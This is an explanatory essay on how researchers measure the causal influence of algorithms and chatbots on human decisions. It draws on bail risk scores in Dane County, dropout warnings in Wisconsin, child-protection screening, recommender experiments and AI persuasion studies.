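
A feed algorithm directly changes what people see, but a risk score in a courtroom can change a decision only through people, and the official who decides is free to ignore it. At one bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, the prosecution asked for a $300 cash bond and the public defender asked the court to release the defendant on his signature. The official called it "a close call", ordered the signature bond and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", the county's risk score, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail*. Officials are rarely this open about following a machine, but his remark does not prove that the score changed the decision. The public defender had asked for the same thing, and the official might have agreed anyway.

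### Four kinds of case

Suppose a judge decides 100 cases after seeing a tool's recommendation, and her decisions match it in 80 of them. Suppose also that she would have matched it in 75 of the same 100 cases without seeing it. If she has only two options, such as release or bail, there are four kinds of case, depending on whether she would match the recommendation after seeing it and whether she would match it without seeing it. The table shows the two most extreme ways the 100 cases could divide.

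| Kind of case | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision either way, in line with the tool | 75 | 55 |
| Same decision either way, against the tool | 20 | 0 |
| Moved towards the tool | 5 | 25 |
| Moved away from the tool | 0 | 20 |
| Decisions the tool changed | 5 | 45 |

Both columns have 80 matches with the tool and 75 without it, so the tool changed at least five decisions and possibly as many as 45. The two agreement rates show only that five more decisions moved towards the tool than away from it.

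A recommendation might lead a judge to decide the opposite way because she distrusts the tool, or because a "high risk" label makes her reread the file and notice that the score rests on old offences. An analyst who says the tool changed exactly five decisions is assuming that she never reacts like this.

Counting agreements can therefore overstate or understate the tool's influence. Of the 80 decisions that matched the tool, at least 55 would have been the same without it. The tool could also have influenced all 20 decisions that went against it.

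High agreement is especially easy to get when a tool nearly always recommends the same thing. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* examined 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023 and found that the city's tool recommended release without bail or other conditions in 88% of cases. A judge who never looked at the tool and released everyone would have agreed with it 88% of the time, and one who released a random 90% of defendants would have agreed about 80% of the time.

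### The Dane County trial

To find out how often a judge would have agreed with a tool anyway, researchers need cases in which the judge does not see the tool's output. Dane County ran an experiment that included such cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that they believed it was the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions.

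The Public Safety Assessment uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new offence, each from 1 to 6, and to flag a risk of violence. Another formula turns these results into a recommendation. The judge can order a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return to court, or cash bail, which the defendant must pay to be released.

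The trial randomised cases rather than judges. A clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and if the number was even, court staff gave the judge a printout with the scores and the recommendation. Nobody but the clerk knew which number would come next, so prosecutors could not time a case to get a printout. With or without a printout, the judge had a police account of the arrest and could hear from the lawyers.

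Early results cover 1,891 people's first arrests in the study. The counts below come from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| Judge's decision | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, as recommended | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail, as recommended | 149 | 173 |
| Signature bond, although the tool recommended cash bail | 195 | 162 |
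| Cash bail, although the tool recommended a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement with the tool | 69.9% | 75.5% |

When the judge did not see the tool's recommendation, his decision matched it in 69.9% of cases. Showing it to him raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), which is unlikely to be due to chance. By the same arithmetic as in the table of 100 cases, seeing the recommendation changed between 6% and 55% of his decisions. The upper figure is hard to believe, because it would mean that every time he saw the recommendation and went against it, he would have agreed with it if he had not seen it.

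Showing the score reduced the share of signature bonds from 57% to 48% where the tool recommended cash bail, and raised it from 85% to 89% where the tool recommended a signature bond. These changes cancelled out, so the judge ordered 705 signature bonds in each group, and comparing only the totals would have missed the effect.

Imai and colleagues also saw hints that showing the score affected men and women differently. In their data, it raised the share of women who got signature bonds from 79% to 84% and lowered the share of men from 74% to 72%. Neither change is large enough to rule out chance.

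The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), uses the full data and again found modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new offence, 45% got a signature bond when the score was available, compared with 58% when it was not. Most of the difference came from more defendants getting bail of $500 or less.

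The prosecutor and the defence lawyer also saw the score, so the trial measures the effect of giving it to the whole courtroom. A high score might have led a prosecutor to ask for cash bail, and the judge might have agreed without giving the score any weight himself. This is realistic, because an older study of bail hearings found that judges relied almost entirely on prosecutors' recommendations.

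### Did the score make decisions more accurate?

A judge can make two kinds of mistake about a defendant. She can order a signature bond for someone who then commits an offence, or demand cash bail from someone who would have committed no offence on a signature bond. Court records show the first mistake but not the second, because nobody sees how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

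Random assignment offers a way around it. Apart from chance, both groups contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Some of them get one, and their good behaviour is visible. The rest get cash bail unnecessarily, and they are invisible. Since the two shares add up to the same total in both groups, any rise in the visible share must be matched by an equal fall in the invisible one:

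change in unnecessary cash bail = −(change in signature bonds followed by good behaviour)

In Imai and colleagues' study, 494 of 943 defendants (52.4%) got a signature bond and committed no new offence without the score, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) with it, so unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by about 0.7 points. Signature bonds followed by a new offence fell from 211 (22.4%) to 202 (21.3%), or by 1.1 points. Together, these two kinds of mistake fell by about 1.7 points, but the margin of error is about seven points either way.

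*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2024 paper, applied this reasoning to slightly updated data, adjusting for differences between the cases, and found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy. The method can show whether the score changed the number of mistakes the judge made, but not the total number. It also assumes that the score affects defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision, which would be false if, for example, a defendant behaved differently because his lawyer had told him his score.

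Agreeing with the tool more often didn't make decisions more accurate, and the tool's own performance may explain why. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. The trial had no group in which it did, and the researchers couldn't observe how some defendants would have behaved on the signature bonds it recommended, so they calculated the best and worst possible results. They still concluded that the tool alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did.

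Griffin and colleagues found that the score had no significant effect on new offences, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or racial fairness. In the group with the score, 28% of defendants committed a new offence, compared with 27% in the group without it. The report offers two tentative explanations. The score may have been poor at telling risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County. Bail itself may also have made little difference. The researchers estimated that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under a lenient decision but not under a stricter one. If that is right, the score could have changed many bail decisions while hardly changing what defendants did afterwards.

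### Risk scores in other courts

Studies of other courts have also mostly found that risk scores had limited influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed studies of risk scores in criminal justice and concluded that the scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They did not search the literature systematically, and most of the studies they reviewed are from the United States.

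According to the review, judges in the Dane County trial followed the recommendations 70% of the time when they had them, but the published counts give 75.5% for those cases. The 70% figure is how often judges' decisions agreed with recommendations they had not seen, so it does not measure how often judges followed a recommendation. The review also describes the trial as a null result, which is fair for accuracy but not for the decisions.

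Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss two field studies of judges overriding a tool. In one, Stevenson and Doleac studied a risk tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges often departed from its advice, and its influence on them fell over time. Departures tended to mean longer sentences for Black defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following the tool every time would have reduced imprisonment and slightly increased reoffending. However, they assumed that people in prison would, if released, have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. This could be wrong if judges imprisoned people for good reasons that the score did not include.

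Angelova and colleagues used the random assignment of cases to 62 judges to compare overrides with the tool's recommendations. Some judges did better than the tool by overriding it, and others did worse. The better judges were less likely to release defendants accused of violence against an adult, for example, while the worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct. But an override rate measures the tool's influence no better than an agreement rate does.

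An influence that fades could look larger in a short study than in a long one. A large Texas county introduced risk assessment overnight, so Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, could compare cases from just before and just after, leaving less time for anything else to change. Bonds that required no money rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months.

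Some weaker studies report larger effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. They call this a small reduction, but if 40% of defendants would otherwise have been incarcerated, it would lower that share to about 30%. The main reason to doubt this result is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

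Researchers can look for all four kinds of case directly by asking people for a decision, showing them the advice and asking again. In one laboratory study the review describes, participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. But people may not want to contradict an answer they have just given, so this method could miss influence the advice would have had if they had seen it first.

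The weak influence found among American judges may not hold in hospitals or welfare offices, where the tools may be more accurate and the people using them may have less time or experience. Many of those tools have been tested in trials. A 2022 survey found 41 randomised trials of machine learning in healthcare.

### How the trial can change the effect

In the Dane County trial, the judge saw the score in about half of the eligible cases. According to Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, the county planned to start printing the score for all eligible defendants in custody on 3 January 2020, after the trial. The trial's estimate applies to this policy only if judges respond to the score the same way when they see it in every case as they did when they saw it in about half.

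Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that they may not. In their model, a judge has a decision in mind for each case. If the tool recommends something else, she follows it with probability J, which depends on her previous cases. Raji and Liu suggest three ways this could happen:

- *Exposure.* A judge who sees scores often makes them part of her routine, so J rises with the share of cases that carry one.
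- *Limited capacity.* A judge can respond to only so many warnings, so J falls as she sees more "high risk" scores.
- *Low trust.* A judge who sees the tool make mistakes stops following it. This matters less in bail hearings, where a judge may not learn for months whether a prediction was right.

Suppose exposure works like this:

J = 0.1 + 0.4 × (share of cases with a score)

Suppose also that in 20 of every 100 cases, the tool recommends cash bail and the judge would otherwise order a signature bond, and that they agree in the rest. When half of the cases have a score, J is 0.3, and showing the score adds six cash bails per 100 cases. When every case has one, J is 0.5, and showing it adds ten. A trial like Dane County's would measure an increase of six, but using the tool in every case would add ten.

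With limited capacity, the trial instead overstates the policy's effect. Suppose half of all scores are "high risk" and J is 0.5 − 0.4 × (share of cases with a "high risk" score). J is then 0.4 during the trial and 0.3 under the full policy, so the trial would show eight extra cash bails per 100 cases, while the full policy would produce six.

Either way, the trial compares cases with a score to cases without one, decided by a judge who sees scores in other cases. It does not include a judge who never sees scores. Both teams that analysed the trial assumed that a score in one case did not affect decisions in others. Imai and colleagues tested this assumption and found no evidence against it. Raji and Liu reply that the test could detect only effects that depend on the order of the cases. The test could not detect a response to the overall share of cases with a score, because that share was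 about half throughout, however the researchers reordered the cases.

Raji and Liu show that the trial's estimate of the full policy's effect could be wrong, but not that it is. When they applied the exposure model to the Dane County data, changing how scores were distributed among simulated judges altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The result for non-white women depends on the model's assumptions about how judges behave and on data from only 154 women.

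Researchers could test the idea on real judges by randomly assigning some to see scores in every case, others in half and others in none. The Dane County trial could not do this because, as Raji and Liu note, only one judge took part. Two judges would not be enough either, because any difference between them might only mean that one was stricter.

### Influence through order, defaults and unread files

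A system can also change an office's decisions without making a recommendation. Suppose a housing office receives 100 applications a week, of which 30 qualify for help, and officials have time to read only 40. If they read the files in order of arrival, they will find about 12 applicants who qualify. If software puts the files that look most urgent on top, the first 40 might include 24. The officials never see a score and would judge each file the same way in either order, but at least 12 applicants get a different result because of the software.

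An experiment that showed officials a score on some files and hid it on others would miss this effect. To detect it, the office would have to randomise the order of the files, for instance by tossing a coin each week to decide whether to sort them by urgency or by date.

The order can also affect how officials judge the files they do read. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that judges sometimes commit the gambler's fallacy, meaning that after several similar decisions they become more likely to decide the next case differently. If software put all the strongest applications together, officials might therefore reject some they would otherwise have approved, even if they had time to read everything.

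Defaults can have an even larger effect. Suppose software fills in the same decision on all 100 forms, and it stands unless an official changes it. The officials review 60 forms and approve half of them on their merits. They leave the default in place on the other 40 without reading them. If the default is approval, 70 applicants succeed. If it is refusal, only 30 do. In both cases the officials make the same judgements and 70% of the final decisions match the default, but the default determines the result for 40 applicants.

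In this example, the default does not affect forms that officials read. In practice it might, particularly if it is a number such as a bail amount. Experiments have found that judges tend to stay close to a figure they have just seen, an effect called anchoring.

Other systems choose which files an official opens. If a tax office investigates only the returns that its software flags, it will never discover fraud in the others. Its records will seem to show that the software catches all the fraud, which is the selective labels problem again. The office can find out what it is missing by also investigating a random sample of the returns that the software did not flag.

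## How is influence measured when one person's gain is another's loss?

Suppose a school district can pay for 100 tutoring places, and 400 students need one. Counsellors used to choose the students. This year the district gives the places to the 100 students a model predicts are most likely to drop out. Either way, 100 students get tutoring, so the model can change only which students get it.

If the counsellors would have chosen 60 of the 100 students the model chose, switching to the model gives places to 40 students and takes them from 40 others. The average effect on getting a place is zero because the number of places is fixed, but the result changes for 80 students.

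The effect on graduation is a separate matter. Let D_i(1) be 1 if student i gets a place under the model and 0 if not, let D_i(0) be the same under the counsellors, and let b_i be the amount by which tutoring raises that student's chance of graduating. Then, if tutoring helps only the student who receives it:

change in expected graduates = Σ [D_i(1) − D_i(0)] × b_i

If tutoring adds 10 percentage points for everyone, the model produces four extra graduates among the 40 students who gained places and loses four among the 40 who missed out. If it adds 20 points for those who gained places and 5 for those who missed out, the district has six more graduates. If those figures are reversed, it has six fewer.

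The bad case is quite possible because a risk score ranks students by how likely they are to drop out, which may have little to do with how much a tutor would help. Tutoring might lower the risk from 80% to 78% for a student who has stopped coming to school, and from 40% to 20% for one who is only failing maths. Even a perfectly accurate model would rank the first student higher.

### Finding out what a place achieves

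Comparing tutored with untutored students will not reveal the benefit of tutoring, because the tutored students were

chosen for the high risk the model assigned them. The same problem arises with Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit, which uses a predictive model to find people likely to lose their homes and offers them services and money. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Preventing homelessness a statistical art to predict and measure the unknown* (2025), 24% of the people whom the model rated high-risk became homeless, compared with 7% of the whole sample. This shows that the model finds people at more than three times the average risk, but it does not show that the help works.

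The California Policy Lab's *New Report* found that people who enrolled in the programme were 71% less likely to enter a shelter or meet a street outreach team within 18 months than similar people who didn't enrol. But people who accept help may have had better prospects to begin with. A randomised trial that began in February 2023 should settle whether the help made the difference. The programme can't serve everyone, so it chooses people for outreach by lottery (California Policy Lab, 2024). The lab expects to analyse outcomes in 2027. The trial will measure the effect of the help on people the model flagged. Testing whether the model chooses better than caseworkers would require another group, chosen by caseworkers.

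A pure lottery passes over some of the neediest people. Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, propose giving needier people a higher chance of a place without guaranteeing them one. The analyst can then correct for the unequal chances by weighting, as with the loan pitches. Wilder and Welle report that a programme can often keep 90% of the value of perfect targeting and still estimate its average effect with a sample less than twice the size of an ordinary trial's. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) adapts the idea to waiting lists by randomising which queue an applicant joins.

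### When an outcome depends on everyone's assignment

When places go to the 100 students with the highest scores, each student's result depends on the other students. If one more high-risk student enrols, the student ranked 100th loses her place although nothing about her has changed. Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, point out that standard statistical tests are invalid when people's results depend on each other in this way, and develop replacements.

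To describe such cases, let z_i be 1 if person i is exposed to the system and 0 if not. Her potential outcome is then

Y_i(z_1, z_2, …, z_n)

and there is a spillover if changing someone else's z changes her outcome while her own z stays the same. Each person now has up to 2ⁿ potential outcomes instead of two, which is far too many to study without simplifying. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a trial in Honduras, made two common assumptions: households could affect each other only within the same village, and all that mattered about the other households was what share of them received the programme.

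Now suppose 200 students apply for the 100 places by letter. The district gives a random half of them an AI writing assistant, and those students write better letters and win more of the places.

| Students | Share who get a place |
|---|---|
| All students, if nobody has the assistant | 50% |
| Students with the assistant, when half have it | 60% |
| Students without the assistant, when half have it | 40% |

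These figures contain three different effects:

- The direct effect is 60% − 40% = +20 points, the difference between having and not having the assistant when half the students have it.
- The spillover effect is 40% − 50% = −10 points, the loss to a student without the assistant because others have it.
- The total effect is 60% − 50% = +10 points, the gain to a student with the assistant compared with nobody having it.

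The total effect is the sum of the other two effects. A properly randomised comparison of the two groups gives a gap of 20 points, half from the assisted students' gain and half from their classmates' loss. Averaged over all 200 students, the effect is zero. Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people can instead understate a vaccine's benefit, because vaccinated people also protect the unvaccinated.

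The 50% is simple arithmetic here because the places are fixed, but we can't calculate how many students would have graduated without the assistant in the same way. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes a solution called two-stage randomisation, in which researchers first randomise whole groups, such as schools, and then individuals within them. Researchers can then use schools where nobody has the assistant to estimate how many students would have graduated without it, provided that schools don't compete with each other for places.

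### A small test and a full launch

If the district gives all 200 students the assistant because of the 20-point difference, 100 of them will get a place, as before. A small test overstates the effect of a full launch when people compete for a fixed number of places.

With recommendation systems, the error often runs the other way. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define algorithm adaptation bias as

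Bias(ρ) = τ_exp(ρ) − τ*

Here ρ is the share of users who get the new algorithm, and τ_exp(ρ) is the difference the experiment measures between them and the remaining users. τ* is the difference between a platform where everyone has the new algorithm and one where everyone has the old one, once users, creators and training data have adjusted to each. Suppose people play games for 30 minutes a day with the old algorithm. With the new one, they play for 33 minutes if everyone has it but only 30.5 if 5% of users do. The experiment measures a gain of 0.5 minutes and the true gain is 3, so the bias is −2.5.

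The bias arises because the 5% are using a platform that developed under the old algorithm. A game that the new algorithm promotes may get too few players to become popular, or too few at once for a multiplayer match. Creators have little reason to redesign their games for such a small audience. Both algorithms also learn mostly from data that the old one generated.

Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games platform Roblox, describe a new thumbnail design that made no significant difference in tests before launch, though key metrics rose after it launched. This happened in two separate launches, and changes to ranking algorithms showed a similar pattern. The mechanism is plausible, but its size is unknown. The paper gives no figures and does not explain how it estimated the effects after launch, so the estimates may rest on a simple before-and-after comparison.

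Effects can also spread to the group that keeps the old version. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that showed a random 10% of users more videos of celebrities urging them to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase persisted for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues think the recommender most likely learned from users' reactions that they wanted more celebrity content. But the platform trains its recommender on everyone's data, so recommendations to the other 90% may have changed in the same way to some extent. That would make the measured gap too small, so the researchers treat it as a lower bound. The spillover was probably small, because the campaign altered only about 0.25% of the videos recommended to the treated users.

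One remedy is to raise the share of users with the new algorithm in stages, for instance from 5% to 50%, and see whether the measured effect changes. Zheng and Zhao also suggest training each algorithm only on data from its own users, though they warn that this can be too expensive.

### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin

An algorithm can correctly identify the people who need help without helping them. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used over 40 facts about each middle-school student to label the student's risk of not finishing high school on time as low, moderate or high. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the labels of about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk students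 and under 70% of the high-risk students. In randomly chosen pairs of one graduate and one non-graduate, the system had given the graduate the better score about 80% of the time.

These figures would be much the same if no teacher had opened the system. To find out whether the label changed anything, Perdomo and colleagues compared students on either side of a threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. The system predicted each student's chance of graduating, added a margin of error of about 0.03, and applied the high-risk label if the result was below 0.785. A student with a prediction of 0.754 was high-risk, and one with 0.756 was moderate-risk. Two such students are almost identical apart from the label. If graduation rates jump at the threshold, the label is the likely cause.

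The researchers fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side of the threshold, using students within 0.01 of it, and measured the gap between the two lines at the threshold.

| Change of label | Effect on graduation (points) | 95% confidence interval | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

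An effect of 4.8 points would be large, about the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect. The estimates apply only to students near the thresholds, and a student with a 30% chance of graduating might respond differently.

Counsellors also have a fixed amount of time. If they took some of it from moderate-risk students to help high-risk ones, students just above the threshold did worse than they would have without the system, and their loss is included in the measured gain. Perdomo and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a student's outcome under a given label is the same whatever labels other students have.

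Schools may not have known what to do with the warnings. The department recommended that they attend to high-risk students first but did not require it, and according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded how schools responded. About a third of districts did not log in even once a year, but the threshold comparison excluded them.

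The individual scores may also have added little to what the state already knew about its schools. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all their data and another only on facts about schools and districts. Of the 11% of students each model rated most at risk, 61% graduated for the first model and 68% for the second. If help adds five percentage points to the chance of graduating for any student who is not already almost certain to graduate, helping either group produces the same number of extra graduates. That argument depends on students benefiting equally, which the researchers could not establish. They also acknowledge that choosing by school misses struggling students in good schools.

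### A trial in child protection

Child protection agencies can't visit every family reported to them. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether an algorithm could help social workers choose, using a randomised trial in one US county with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five met each weekday morning to decide which families an investigator should visit. For a random set of families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. They looked up the score in at least 73% of those decisions.

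Access to the score left the overall rate of investigation unchanged, but hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children in the group with access. Investigations increased for children who were suffering harm and decreased for children in better health. The tool therefore seems to have improved outcomes by changing which children were investigated.

The workers did not simply investigate more children with high scores. Their notes suggest that a score summarising the family's history left them more time to discuss recent changes at home. Grimon and Mills think the workers may have been weighing how much good a visit would do (the b_i of the tutoring example), while the algorithm predicted only the level of risk. This fits the results, though the trial did not test it directly. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that was legally and practically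 infeasible, but the researchers estimate that the algorithm alone would probably have done worse than the workers who used it.

Both groups were investigated at the same rate, so families with a score did not, on balance, take visits away from the others. The doubling in the writing-assistant example is therefore less of a worry here. But because the trial randomised families, the same worker could handle both kinds of case and apply habits learned from the tool to families without a score. This spillover would make the measured effect too small.

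The result comes from a single county, and a broader study is less encouraging. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) used data on more than a million investigations in 121 US counties, without random assignment. Adopting risk tools reduced confirmed cases of maltreatment among Black and Hispanic children but increased them among poorer and high-risk children. An increase in confirmed cases is harder to interpret than a fall in injuries, because it could mean that investigators found more of the abuse already happening.

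### Predictions that change what they predict

When a dropout warning succeeds, the student gets help and graduates, so the prediction looks wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The paper's example is self-fulfilling. A bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

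In both cases, measured accuracy is misleading. Suppose a model flags 100 students, of whom 40 would drop out without help. If the help is useless, 40 drop out. If it saves 30 of them, only 10 do, and the model appears right about 10% of the students it flagged instead of 40%. An official who judged the model by its accuracy would think worse of it because the help worked. The bank's model can look better than it deserves because acting on its predictions can help make them come true.

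Developers usually respond to falling accuracy by retraining the model on newer data. But if the model's own predictions changed those data, each new version changes them again. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ, and they define its performative risk as

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ is the error on one case, Z. This is the model's average error in the conditions that it helps to create, whereas ordinary machine learning treats those conditions as fixed.

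Imagine a group of students whose dropout risk is 40% if their school receives no warning. The higher the predicted risk, the more the school helps:

actual risk = 40 − 0.5 × predicted risk

The first model predicts 40%, the school helps a lot, and only 20% drop out. After retraining, the model predicts 20%, the school does less, and 30% drop out. The next version predicts 30%, and 25% drop out. The figures settle at 26.7%, where prediction and outcome agree and retraining no longer changes anything. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability. The average prediction is now exactly right, and the model has reduced the dropout rate by 13.3 points, but comparing its predictions with the outcomes does not show that reduction.

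Repeated retraining doesn't always lead to a stable model. Suppose a school helps only students whose predicted dropout risk is above 50%, and all of them stay while everyone else drops out. If the model predicts 100% for every student, no one drops out. The retrained model then predicts 0%, everyone drops out, and the cycle repeats forever. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining does converge if the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions and outcomes are not too sensitive to changes in the model.

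The economist Oskar Morgenstern believed that any influential economic forecast must invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) recounts how three other scholars replied that if outcomes respond continuously to forecasts, some forecast will match the outcome it causes, as 26.7% does here. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) goes further and proves that accurate predictions of social events are always possible, however people react to them, but often undesirable. If a school gives up on every student with a high predicted risk, its predictions may come true because the school acted on them.

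A district could separate a model's accuracy from its influence by hiding the predictions for a random group of students. If 40% of that group dropped out, compared with 26.7% of the others, the warnings would seem to have lowered the dropout rate. But with only 100 tutoring places, hiding a student's score could give her place to someone else, and part of the difference would then come from students like her losing tutoring. To account for this, the district would also need some schools that did not use the model.

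## When does a change of opinion become a changed act or a changed election?

A chatbot can change a voter's opinion without changing her vote, and it can change thousands of votes without changing who wins. A claim that AI swung an election therefore depends on five quantities:

1. Reach: the share of voters who received the message.
2. Switching: the share of those voters who decided to vote differently because of it.
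3. Persistence: the share of these switches that lasted until people voted.
4. Action: the share of people still meaning to switch who actually did.
5. Closeness: how far apart the candidates would have been without the message.

Suppose one million people vote in an election with two candidates. One campaign's chatbot reaches 10% of them, 4% of those decide to switch to its candidate, and half of these switches last until election day. If everyone who still means to switch does so, 2,000 votes change hands. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 4,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points:

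change in margin = 2 × voters × reach × switching × persistence × action

The 4% has to be a net figure relative to a comparison condition. For every 100 people the chatbot reaches, the candidate has four more supporters than she would have had among them without it.

### Chatbots in three elections

In December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* in which chatbots argued for one of the two main candidates in a national election. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table combines figures that Gabriela Czarnek gave in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* with an upper figure for Canada and Poland from an AFP report in Vanguard.

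| Election | Participants | Shift among supporters of the other candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, November 2024 | over 2,300 | 3.9 points towards Harris, 2.3 towards Trump |
| Canada, April 2025 | over 1,500 | up to about 10 points |
| Poland, May 2025 | over 2,100 | up to about 10 points |

*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same issue (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), reports that a conversation raised support for the chatbot's candidate by an average of two or three points across all the American participants. It puts the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point.

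The 3.9 points may be a before-and-after change rather than the difference between talking to the chatbot and not talking to it. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, says participants were randomly matched with a chatbot supporting one candidate or the other, and Czarnek describes the experiments in the same way. Neither account mentions a group that talked to no chatbot or chatted about something else. If there was no such group, the randomised comparison is between chatbots supporting opposing candidates.

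Suppose likely Trump voters move four points towards Harris after a pro-Harris chat and one point towards Trump after a pro-Trump chat. The difference between the chatbots is five points, which is more than either one moved people. The four points could be too high, because regression to the mean would have moved some extreme first ratings towards the middle, and so towards Harris, without any chat. If that accounts for one point in each group, the pro-Harris chatbot moved people by three points and the pro-Trump chatbot by two. Such drift is probably small over a few minutes, so it makes the exact size of the effect uncertain but is no reason to think there was no effect.

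A shift of four points on the scale also does not necessarily mean that 4% of voters switched candidates. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 still prefers the same candidate, while someone who moves from 48 to 52 now prefers the other. The researchers therefore asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. David Rand, a senior author, told AFP that about one in 25 of the Americans and about one in ten of the Canadians and Poles switched. He added that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes".

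Rand said that about a third of the effect in the United States remained after a month, which would be about 1.3 of the original 3.9 points. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, the American conversations took place in late August and early September, about two months before the election. If the effect kept fading at the same rate, about 0.4 points would have been left on election day. The Canadian conversations took place in the last week of the campaign, so the effect had much less time to fade.

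When the researchers stopped the chatbots from citing facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, explain why random assignment alone cannot establish that the facts changed people's minds. It identifies the effect of giving a chatbot certain instructions, but the participant also helps to shape the conversation. They imagine a therapist and an internet troll assigned to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down and the troll trades insults with it, so their conversations differ greatly for reasons that may also affect their politics. The Polish result is good evidence that telling a chatbot to avoid facts makes it less persuasive. Comparing participants who happened to hear many facts with those who heard few would provide much weaker evidence.

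### Donations and signatures

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that had a control group and involved real money. It covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was an AI or a human. In the first three of its four experiments, the partner argued for a position on a British policy issue. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people's agreement relative to the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

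| Human persuaders | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater. That restriction also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, so it is unclear whether speed, length or the number of claims mattered most.

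In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The relevant figure is 21.3 pence for a charity that would otherwise contact nobody, and the difference of 14.7 pence for one that would otherwise have canvassers send the messages. The canvassers had to type, so the experiment doesn't show how the AI would compare with a canvasser on a doorstep.

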